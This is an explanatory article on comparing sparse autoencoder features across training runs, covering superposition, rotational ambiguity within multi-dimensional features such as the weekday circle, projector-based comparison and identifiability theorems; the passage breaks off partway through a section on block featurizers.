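# Comparing interpretability features across training runs with subspace geometry

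## What it means for two training runs to find the same feature

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Dictionary learning, a widely used method, rewrites those numbers as sums of a few learned parts, in the hope that each part corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text, a percent sign or a day of the week. Dictionary training starts from random values, and two runs on the same network often return different parts. Sometimes one run has found a property of the network that the other missed, and sometimes both have found the same structure but describe it along different axes. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of "the same feature", and several reasonable definitions exist that can disagree about the same pair of features.

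### Activations and the linear picture

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, a list of $d$ numbers that can be treated as a vector $x$ in $d$-dimensional space. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, $d$ is 768.

The individual entries of an activation rarely mean anything simple. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, that is, its own mixture of neurons. Few features are present in any one input, so the overlaps between directions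 cause little confusion. On this picture an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is a vector of length one giving the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. For any given $x$, most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero.

### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

Any model that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few parts is a featurizer. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose parts are single directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

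$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} .$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, called the code, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $z$. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation value of one learned unit, called a latent, and column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction $d_i$. When a latent is active, or fires, on an input, the decoder adds $z_i d_i$ to $\hat{x}$. Dictionaries are large. For example, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

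Good reconstruction alone does not force the code to be sparse, and the main SAE designs differ in how they enforce it. The older design adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the activation values, to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

Training keeps each decoder direction at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every $z_i$ and doubling every $d_i$. The penalty also causes shrinkage. Suppose an activation extends 3 units along the direction of a single latent and $\lambda = 1$. The best value for that latent minimises $(3 - z)^2 + z$, which gives 2.5 instead of 3.

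A TopK SAE computes all the latents, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. It drops the L1 penalty, so its loss is just the squared error. The experimenter sets the number of active latents directly, and no term in the loss shrinks their values towards zero. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs better than ReLU with L1 at equal sparsity, by a margin that grows with scale. L1 penalizes the total size of the code, whereas TopK caps only the number of active latents, and this difference matters when comparing runs.

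### What a new seed changes

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated its effect by training SAEs on the same layer of the same network, with the same text in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. SAE training does not change the network, so the runs use identical activations.

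Latents have no inherent order, so latent 412 in one run may be latent 9,077 in another run with a different seed, and any comparison has to pair them up first. A new seed can also change which latents the SAE learns, because the loss is non-convex and training from different starting weights leads to different local optima. In the largest case that Paulo and Belrose report, the two dictionaries shared only 30% of their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible explanations for a latent that fails to reappear. Its direction may be absent from the new dictionary, or the new dictionary may use different axes for the same region of activation space.

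### The days of the week

A choice of axes arises only when a feature needs more than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They took SAEs for GPT-2 small and the larger Mistral 7B, grouped latents whose decoder directions were close together, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. For one group, the rebuilt activations formed a circle with the days of the week in calendar order. The circle lies in the plane of the group's second and third principal components (the directions along which the points vary most, taken in order). Its radius varies with the first component, which tracks the signal's overall intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

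A single direction cannot represent the days of the week arranged in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value on the axis that runs from the center through Monday. Engels and colleagues call a feature multi-dimensional if it needs two or more coordinates and does not split into independent simpler features. They provide statistical tests for the second condition. A place's latitude and longitude might not meet it if the two vary independently.

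They also checked that the models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers then overwrote the model's position on the circle with that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the other day almost as much as swapping the entire activation did.

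Such a feature remains linear in the sense that matters for dictionary learning. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates the claim that features have one dimension from the claim that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling; a plane is compatible with the second claim. The weighted sum then needs only a small change, which Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, write as

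$$x = \sum_i V_i z_i + \xi .$$

Here $V_i$ is a matrix with one column per dimension of feature $i$, $z_i$ is a short list of coordinates instead of one number, and $\xi$ is noise. Some newer featurizers are designed to learn such multidimensional features as blocks, which are groups of directions that switch on or off together. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a circle of colours, where the whole circle can become active as one unit.

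The days of the week could lie on a circle without the points between them meaning anything. Olah suggested that a point for "midnight on Tuesday" lying between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence for a continuous feature, and Engels and colleagues saw "very early" and "very late" move a day slightly towards its neighbours. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this more closely, chiefly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model holds seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle.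 This makes little difference to the geometry, since seven points on a circle define the same plane as the whole circle, but it limits what anyone can claim the plane represents.

### Span, orthonormal basis and projector

Comparing planes requires three concepts from linear algebra. The span of a set of vectors is every vector you can get by scaling and adding them, and it is a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. An orthonormal basis of a subspace is a set of unit vectors that span it and are at right angles to each other. The projector onto a subspace is the matrix that sends any vector to the nearest point in the subspace. If the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis of the subspace, the projector is $P = VV^{\top}$.

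Take an activation space of only three dimensions, and let the weekday circle lie in the plane of the first two. Run A describes the plane with the basis

$$v_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad v_2 = (0, 1, 0),$$

and run B with

$$w_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.8, 0.6, 0).$$

Both pairs are orthonormal and both span the same plane. For the activation $x = (1, 2, 5)$, run A has the coordinates 1 and 2, and run B has 2.2 and 0.4. The coordinates differ, yet each run rebuilds the same point, $(1, 2, 0)$: for run B, $2.2\,w_1 + 0.4\,w_2 = (1.32 - 0.32,\; 1.76 + 0.24,\; 0)$. The projectors agree entry by entry:

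$$VV^{\top} = WW^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A subspace has many orthonormal bases but exactly one projector, which makes the projector the natural thing to compare.

Comparing the directions one at a time gives a different result. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is their dot product when both vectors have length one. Gerasimov et al. and Paulo and Belrose both count a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. The direction $v_2$ has a cosine of 0.8 with $w_1$, so it passes, but $v_1$ has cosines of 0.6 and −0.8 with run B's pair, so it fails. This method would count half of run A's directions as missing from run B, although the two planes are identical.

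### Four kinds of agreement

Two runs can therefore agree on a subspace without agreeing on directions. They can also agree, or fail to, on when their latents fire and on what those latents do to the model's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give exact definitions for individual latents. Agreement in direction is the cosine between decoder directions, $\langle d_j, d_k\rangle$. Agreement in firing pattern is

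$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}} ,$$

with the averages taken over a set of inputs. It is 0 when the latents are never active together and 1 when their activation values rise and fall in exact proportion. For agreement in effect, one removes a latent's contribution $z_j d_j$ from the activation, lets the rest of the network run, and records how the output changes. The score compares these changes, input by input, for the two latents.

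Direction is the easiest of these to measure, because it needs only the SAE weights and no text. A high cosine shows that two latents add similar vectors, but, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out, it does not test whether they are active on the same tokens. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that similarity in direction and similarity in firing pattern can differ completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Suppose both runs split a "Tuesday" direction between two latents, one for the start of a sentence and one for everywhere else. The sentence-start latent from one run and the everywhere-else latent from the other then have a cosine of 1 but never fire together. If two perpendicular directions always appear together in equal strength, a latent for one and a latent for the other have a cosine of 0 but identical firing patterns.

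A latent's effect depends on its activations, its direction, and the layers that follow. If those layers acted as a single linear map, the agreement in effect between two latents would equal $\rho(j,k)$ times the cosine between their directions after the map. Latents that never fire together therefore cannot score as having the same effect, however closely their directions align, but two perpendicular directions can have the same effect if the later layers map them to the same direction. Real networks are not linear, and Suvorikova and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation that holds when the removed contribution is small.

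Whether two latents appear to have the same effect depends on how the effect is measured. Bricken and colleagues found a pair of latents, in two different networks, that both fire on an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. Their firing patterns correlate at 0.98, but the lists of output tokens they promote correlate negatively. This conflict was mostly noise, because both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next and differ on tokens to which the model already gave low probability. When the researchers weighted each latent's effect by the token that followed in the text, similarity in effect agreed well with similarity in firing pattern across the dictionary.

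### One network or two

Directions and subspaces can be compared only within a common coordinate system. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of one network share a coordinate system because their decoder directions are vectors in the same space. This isn't true of SAEs trained on two separately trained networks, even when the networks have the same architecture and training set.

Two training runs can represent the same feature in different directions because the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has a rotational symmetry. Its layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *ARO* (2026) explains that if we apply a rotation $R$ to the output of every matrix that adds to the stream, and undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream, the network computes exactly the same function, provided we use the same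 $R$ for the embeddings, all the layers and the output head. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) credits the observation to Elhage and colleagues, who described the residual stream as having no privileged basis. There is no reason for training to favour one rotation over another, so knowing which direction represents Tuesday in one network doesn't help us find it in another.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine separately trained copies of the small model Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than predicting their mean would. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two networks on one batch of activations. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance, within 2.5 percentage points of the baseline for an SAE on its own network. Nobody has yet repeated the test on models with ten billion parameters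 or more. Methods for aligning whole networks, such as those in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), also estimate a rotation for the residual stream, but they look only for a reordering of the neurons inside the feed-forward layers.

Firing patterns and output effects can be compared without such alignment, because both networks can process the same text and predict tokens from the same vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues therefore used these two measures to compare dictionaries from two one-layer transformers with different seeds. The median latent in one dictionary had a firing correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other, compared with 0.46 for the networks' neurons.

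## Why the axes inside a subspace can be arbitrary, and what can fix them

Two runs can describe the weekday plane with different pairs of axes and still reconstruct the same points. If both pairs have the same training loss, only the random initialization determines which pair a run learns. Rotational ambiguity is this freedom to rotate the axes inside a subspace without changing the reconstruction or the sparsity penalty. Some featurizers and datasets don't allow it, so the first step in comparing runs is to check whether anything fixes the axes.

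### Rotating a block without changing the loss

Take a block whose $b$ directions form an orthonormal basis of its subspace, and write them as the rows of a matrix $D$. For a given activation, the block's code is a row of $b$ numbers, $z$, and the block adds the vector $zD$ to the reconstruction. Now let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, point out that

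$$zD = z\,(Q^{\top}Q)\,D = (zQ^{\top})(QD).$$

The right-hand side describes a second block with directions $QD$ and code $zQ^{\top}$. Both blocks add the same vector on every input, so the reconstruction error is the same.

The sparsity cost could still differ, but in most block featurizers it depends on $z$ only through its norm, $\lVert z\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Some of these featurizers keep the $k$ blocks with the largest norms, and others shrink every norm by a fixed amount and drop the blocks that reach zero. Since

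$$\lVert zQ^{\top}\rVert_2^2 = zQ^{\top}Qz^{\top} = \lVert z\rVert_2^2 ,$$

both versions of the block switch on for the same inputs and cost the same. The encoder is no obstacle either. If it computes $z = xW + c$, then replacing $W$ with $WQ^{\top}$ and $c$ with $cQ^{\top}$ produces the rotated code exactly. Every trained solution therefore belongs to a continuous family of solutions with identical loss.

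Fel and colleagues want this symmetry because, they argue, if the feature is the subspace, a penalty on the feature should not depend on the basis chosen for it. For the same reason, they leave out the ReLU that ordinary SAEs apply to each coordinate. It would allow only non-negative coordinates, confining each block to a cone inside its subspace.

### What survives a rotation

Replacing $D$ with $QD$ leaves the projector unchanged, because $(QD)^{\top}(QD) = D^{\top}Q^{\top}QD = D^{\top}D$. The norm of the code, which measures how strongly the whole block is active, also stays the same. So do the distances between codes, and therefore the shape of any cloud of points. The weekday circle keeps its radius and the order of the days, although the days may run in the opposite direction if $Q$ includes a reflection.

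No single coordinate carries over from one run to another, and neither does a label attached to it. Suppose the first coordinate in run A is highest on Tuesday, and a researcher names it "early in the week". In run B, the two coordinates might peak on Thursday and Saturday. Run B represents the week just as well, but neither of its coordinates fits that label. Anything computed from one coordinate at a time, such as how often it exceeds a threshold or which texts give it the highest values, also fails to carry over.

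A linear classifier that takes the whole code as input is safer, because it can absorb $Q$ into its weights. Dalili and Mahdavi used one to test SASA, their block featurizer. For each of ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months and countries, the classifier predicted from the code which member a text mentioned. Its accuracy averaged 86.2% using one six-dimensional block, compared with 68.9% using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. Rotating the block would not change the information available to a refitted classifier.

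### Three axes that all fail to match

Suppose runs A and B find the same three-dimensional subspace, and run B's axes are run A's multiplied by

$$Q = I - \tfrac{2}{3}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of three ones. Each row has length one, since $\tfrac19 + \tfrac49 + \tfrac49 = 1$, and the dot product of any two rows is $-\tfrac29 - \tfrac29 + \tfrac49 = 0$. The matrix is therefore orthogonal. It reflects the space across the plane perpendicular to $(1,1,1)$.

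Its entries are the cosines between run B's axes and run A's. Each axis in one run has a cosine of 1/3 with one axis of the other run and −2/3 with the remaining two. The best absolute cosine for every axis is therefore 0.667, which is below the common threshold of 0.7. Someone comparing single directions would conclude that run B found nothing that run A found, even though the two projectors are equal.

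Absolute values are appropriate here because a block's coordinates can be negative, so an axis and its opposite are interchangeable. Latents in an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so comparisons between them normally keep the sign. Keeping the sign in this example would lower the best cosine to 0.333.

An activation 3 units along run A's first axis has the code $(3, 0, 0)$ in run A and $(1, -2, -2)$ in run B. An activation 3 units along run A's second axis has the codes $(0, 3, 0)$ and $(-2, 1, -2)$. All four codes have norm 3, and the two activations are $\sqrt{18}$ apart in both runs. But the sum of absolute values for each activation is 3 in run A and 5 in run B.

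Two-dimensional subspaces produce the opposite error. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ gives each axis absolute cosines of $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$ with the other run's axes. Their squares sum to 1, so the larger is at least $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$. Every axis therefore passes the 0.7 threshold, even at 45 degrees, where each of run B's axes lies midway between run A's two axes. (One axis in the earlier weekday example failed only because that comparison kept the sign.) In $b$ dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is at least $1/\sqrt{b}$, which is 0.577 for three dimensions and 0.5 for four. A match rate at a fixed threshold depends partly on how many dimensions the features have.

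### Sparsity on each coordinate

An L1 penalty is one thing that can fix the axes, because it penalises exactly the sum that came to 3 and 5 above. If activations usually lie along one of run A's axes at a time, an SAE trained with L1 incurs a lower penalty for run A's description than for run B's. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) considers an idealised SAE whose encoder always finds the best code, and derives the conditions the data must meet for L1 to fix the axes.

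Dorrell's central result is a condition that any optimum of the L1 loss must satisfy. In the case of two features, the pair is stable at any angle between their directions if each feature takes its full range of values on the inputs where the other is off. Even strongly correlated features can meet this condition. The pair becomes unstable when the two are never off together and their directions are closely aligned, because the SAE can then blend them with little penalty. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on data of each kind, and the dictionaries recovered the features only where the condition held. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", are stable if their directions are perpendicular, and at any angle if each category is absent at least half the time.

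These properties depend on the dataset as well as the network. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied the condition on their training data but increasingly violated it as the test data became less similar to that data. Sparsity might therefore fix different axes on different bodies of text.

A sparsity penalty can't fix the axes for a feature spread evenly around a circle. If we rotate all the decoder directions in the plane by the same angle, each activation gets the loss that another, equally likely activation had before, so the average loss stays the same. This is true even though the L1 penalty on an individual activation depends on the choice of axes.

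L1 can also favor adding a third latent to a two-dimensional subspace. For the activation $(3, 3)$ and the loss from the previous section with $\lambda = 1$, two latents along the axes each take the value 2.5, which gives a squared error of 0.5 and a penalty of 5. A single latent along the diagonal takes the value 3.74, which gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 3.74. The total loss falls from 5.5 to 3.99, although the diagonal latent adds nothing to the span.

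Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general version. Suppose a feature's activations are uniform on a sphere inside its subspace, the dictionary has one latent per axis, and the penalty isn't too strong. Adding a latent in any other direction within the subspace then lowers the average loss. If the dictionary has a fixed size and its spare latents duplicate the axes, slightly tilting a duplicate also lowers the loss. Training on such a feature therefore favours many latents at different angles, and those angles can differ between runs. The proof covers the L1 penalty with ideal codes, and they note that it doesn't establish that TopK training has to break up features this way.

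The days of the week are an intermediate case. If the model represents them as seven discrete states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, the data are less symmetric than a full circle, and a sparse dictionary could learn one direction per day.

### Independent coordinates

Statistical independence can also single out axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for coordinates where the value of one gives no information about the others. Suppose two separate coin tosses set two coordinates to +1 or −1, so the data lie at the corners of a square. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the corners lie on the new axes, so whenever one new coordinate is non-zero, the other is zero. These new coordinates are dependent, so requiring independence picks out the original axes, up to their order, sign and scale.

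ICA fails for Gaussian data. Two independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance form a round cloud, and they remain independent after any rotation. ICA therefore requires that at most one coordinate be Gaussian.

ICA also fails for the circle, but for a different reason. A point on a circle of radius one has coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, whose squares always sum to 1. The coordinates constrain each other whichever axes we choose, so there are no independent axes to find. By definition, a multi-dimensional feature does not split into independent parts, so ICA cannot determine its axes.

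Independent subspace analysis was designed for such features. It sorts coordinates into groups and assumes independence only between groups, so under suitable conditions it determines each group's subspace but not the axes within it. Fel and colleagues trace the use of subspaces as visual features to Hyvärinen and Hoyer, who applied the method to natural images in 2000. Their features reproduced a property of complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a striped pattern regardless of exactly where its light and dark bands fall. Shifting the bands changes the coordinates within the group but leaves the group's overall strength roughly constant.

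Researchers can also choose axes by convention, for example by taking the principal components of the data. This makes the axes reproducible if the variances along them differ. For evenly spaced points on a circle, the two variances are equal, so principal components don't determine any axes. Even when the axes are reproducible, the convention doesn't make them meaningful, and a change of dataset can move them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared dictionaries fitted to different datasets, using two large models that represent whole texts as vectors. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a match at a cosine of 0.7, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%).

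### The network's own nonlinearity

Some axes inside a network are fixed regardless of the featurizer. A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry of a vector separately, so rotating the vector first can change the result, even if the rotation is undone afterward. For example, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, it becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The coordinates in which the nonlinearity acts are therefore part of the computation.

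Those coordinates are the layer's neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Two SAE runs on the same network therefore have the same neuron axes, which neither run had to learn.

Axes can be fixed without being meaningful, and researchers disagree about how meaningful neurons are. Part of the original case for dictionary learning was that some neurons respond to unrelated kinds of text. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread such evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on the treatment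 of weak activations and what counts as a single job.

Later tests mostly support a weaker version of the claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have one role or one dominant role, though some have several unrelated ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about the password cracker John the Ripper and text about the Gospel writer John. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases.

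None of this supplies axes for a plane in the residual stream, where many SAEs are trained and which has no privileged basis. Many neurons write to the stream at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold. A weekday plane could easily combine the outputs of many neurons, with none of them pointing along an axis a featurizer would choose.

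### Theorems on when two runs must agree

An identifiability theorem states conditions under which the data leave only one possible answer. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines SAEs as identifiable if two independent runs with unlimited data produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, after reordering the latents and flipping signs. The definition does not allow for rotations, so two runs that find the same plane but use different axes within it do not meet it.

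The classical theory starts from the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation can have two different exact codes with $k$ active latents each, because subtracting one code from the other would give a set of at most $2k$ linearly dependent directions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a recent extension to TopK SAEs, which says that an SAE that reconstructs perfectly with exactly $k$ active latents meets the spark condition and its features are unique up to order and scale.

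When several latents cover a plane, any three of their directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and can exceed $2k$ only when $k = 1$. SAEs for language models typically have dozens of active latents, so such a plane breaks this condition.

Real SAEs also never reconstruct perfectly, and Nelson and colleagues prove a version that tolerates error. They require that the dictionary roughly preserve lengths,

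$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 ,$$

for every code $z$ that uses only latents active on one or the other of two observed inputs. They also assume that the latents occur in varied enough combinations, with no two always active together, and that their values vary freely within each combination. If both runs then reconstruct almost every activation well, their dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error.

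Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't always determine which latents activate: for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. On synthetic data with known directions, their best model had an average cosine of 0.999 between matched directions from different runs, close to the ideal. The same design reached only 0.797 on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, slightly below the 0.813 of a standard TopK SAE. The design's reconstruction error was 0.148 on Pythia, compared with 0.001 on the synthetic data, so it was far from the conditions under which the theorem guarantees agreement.

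Peng and colleagues instead make assumptions about the network. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed dictionary, that this dictionary does not shrink sparse codes too much, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with a rich variety of strengths. The dictionary is then unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary that describes all the activations exactly can use fewer features per input, and a smaller one needs at least twice as many features on some inputs.

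They extend this to dictionaries too small to hold every feature, whose reconstructions are only approximate. Under similar assumptions, such a dictionary recovers each feature whose frequency is large enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. The theorem predicts that common features should persist as dictionaries grow. In the two models they tested, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents.

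Dorrell summarises two further results. Cui and colleagues prove that features can be recovered when they are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. Tang and colleagues show that only the true features minimise an approximate loss. The approximation is valid when features are sparse enough.

The theorems of Nelson and Peng both require that any two features sometimes occur separately. Peng and colleagues remark that nobody could disentangle two features that always appear together. The axes of a multi-dimensional feature always appear together, because the feature switches on as a whole. The theorems can explain why two runs agree on "French text", but they don't apply to the axes of the weekday plane.

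Ordinary features can run into a milder form of the problem. Suppose a "jazz" feature $j$ is active only when a "music" feature $i$ is. Peng and colleagues note that for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two directions. Both descriptions use two non-negative latents that fire on exactly the same inputs as before, but the "jazz" direction has changed. If the original directions are perpendicular and $\lambda = 2$, the new "jazz" direction has a cosine of only 0.447 with the old one. The change is a skew instead of a rotation, and the two directions still span the same plane.

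### Recovering the subspace instead of the axes

Even if the data cannot determine the axes, it can still be possible to prove that a method recovers the subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi do this for SASA. They consider a single feature whose activations are spread uniformly over a sphere in its subspace. One block is active per input, and each block has at least as many dimensions as the feature. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the singular values of each block's reconstruction map, which is the product of its decoder and encoder matrices. This penalty discourages unused dimensions. If its weight is positive but small enough, then at every global minimum almost all inputs go to one block, and that block's map spans exactly the feature's subspace.

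The proof compares ways of dividing the sphere between blocks. The inputs assigned to any block, however small its share, vary along every dimension of the feature. A second block would therefore add the penalty again in each dimension, so using one block for all the inputs gives a lower penalty. This is the opposite of the L1 result, where extra directions lower the loss.

Under the theorem, a block's reconstruction map is unique up to the block's index. The decoder directions are not unique, because an invertible change to the decoder leaves the map unchanged if the encoder changes by the inverse. The paper's first version made the stronger claim that the block itself was unique up to its index and a rotation. The current theorem is enough to compare subspaces, because the map determines the span, which determines the projector.

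It covers a single feature at the ideal minimum of the loss, whereas a real activation mixes several features with noise, and the encoder has to pick out the right blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi leave that case to future work. They also caution that learning a subspace does not automatically make the coordinates inside it interpretable, and they often relied on manual inspection to interpret SASA's blocks.

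## Extracting a subspace from each run

A standard SAE returns single directions, so comparing runs by subspace takes an extra step. Researchers can train a featurizer whose units are blocks, group the latents of an existing SAE, or divide the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces without a dictionary. In each case they must decide how many dimensions a subspace has, and a poor choice can make the same structure look different in two runs.

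### Why one feature takes up many latents

Suppose a feature's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE may use only one latent at a time to reconstruct them. Each latent can reproduce only the points on one line through the center, so the error at any other point is its distance to the nearest line. With $N$ evenly spaced lines, the largest error is $\sin(90^\circ/N)$. Keeping it below 0.1 takes 16 lines, and below 0.05 takes 32. An ordinary SAE needs twice as many latents, because its latents can't take negative values and each covers only half a line. Two perpendicular axes would reproduce every point exactly if both coordinates could be non-zero at once.

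Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Let a feature span $m$ dimensions, with activations at distance $t$ from the origin that fill at least a small patch of the sphere. If the SAE uses at most $k$ latents for the feature on any input and its error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the number of latents it needs is at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k}, \qquad k < m,$$

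where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For the circle, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the count. For a four-dimensional feature and one active latent, the exponent is 3, and halving the error multiplies the bound by eight. Once $k$ reaches $m$, a basis of $m$ directions is enough.

They also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features from known subspaces. With 64 active latents per input, the SAE spread each 16-dimensional feature over about 32 latents. With 32 active latents per input, or about eight per feature, it spread each 16-dimensional feature over 647 latents and reconstructed those features much less accurately. It spread each four-dimensional feature over about eight latents in both cases.

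The bound gives the number of latents an SAE needs, but not which dictionary training will produce. Fel and colleagues argue that training favors many latents because ordinary sparsity penalizes every active coordinate. Using one latent for each region of a curved feature then incurs a smaller penalty than using all its coordinates everywhere. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an ideal sparse decoder represents a curved feature compactly. They report that the paper also finds "dilution" in trained SAEs for language models, meaning that the SAEs scatter such features across redundant latents.

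### Featurizers made of blocks

A block featurizer measures sparsity by the number of active blocks instead of active coordinates, so a feature can use several coordinates in a block without making the code less sparse. Fel and colleagues built three versions, and SASA is a fourth. All four use a linear decoder that adds up the contributions of the active blocks. They select blocks by the norm of their code, so the axes inside a block are free to rotate.

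| Featurizer | Encoder | Which blocks are active | Constraint or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Separate linear map | The $k$ with the largest norms | A cap on the overall size of each decoder block |
| Grassmannian | The decoder's transpose times one learned number | The $k$ with the largest norms | Orthonormal directions within each block |
| Group lasso | Separate linear map | Those whose norm exceeds a learned threshold | A penalty on the sum of the block norms |
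| SASA | Separate linear map | The $s$ with the largest norms | A penalty on the singular values of each block's reconstruction map |

In the group-lasso version, a threshold of 1 shrinks the code $(3, 4)$ from norm 5 to norm 4, which gives $(2.4, 3.2)$. The number of active blocks varies between inputs, so Fel and colleagues compare this version with the others at the same average number of active blocks. In the Grassmannian version, the directions in a block gradually stop being perpendicular to each other during training, so they make them perpendicular again every 20 steps.

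SASA's penalty, known as the nuclear norm, lets a wide block adapt to a feature with fewer dimensions.

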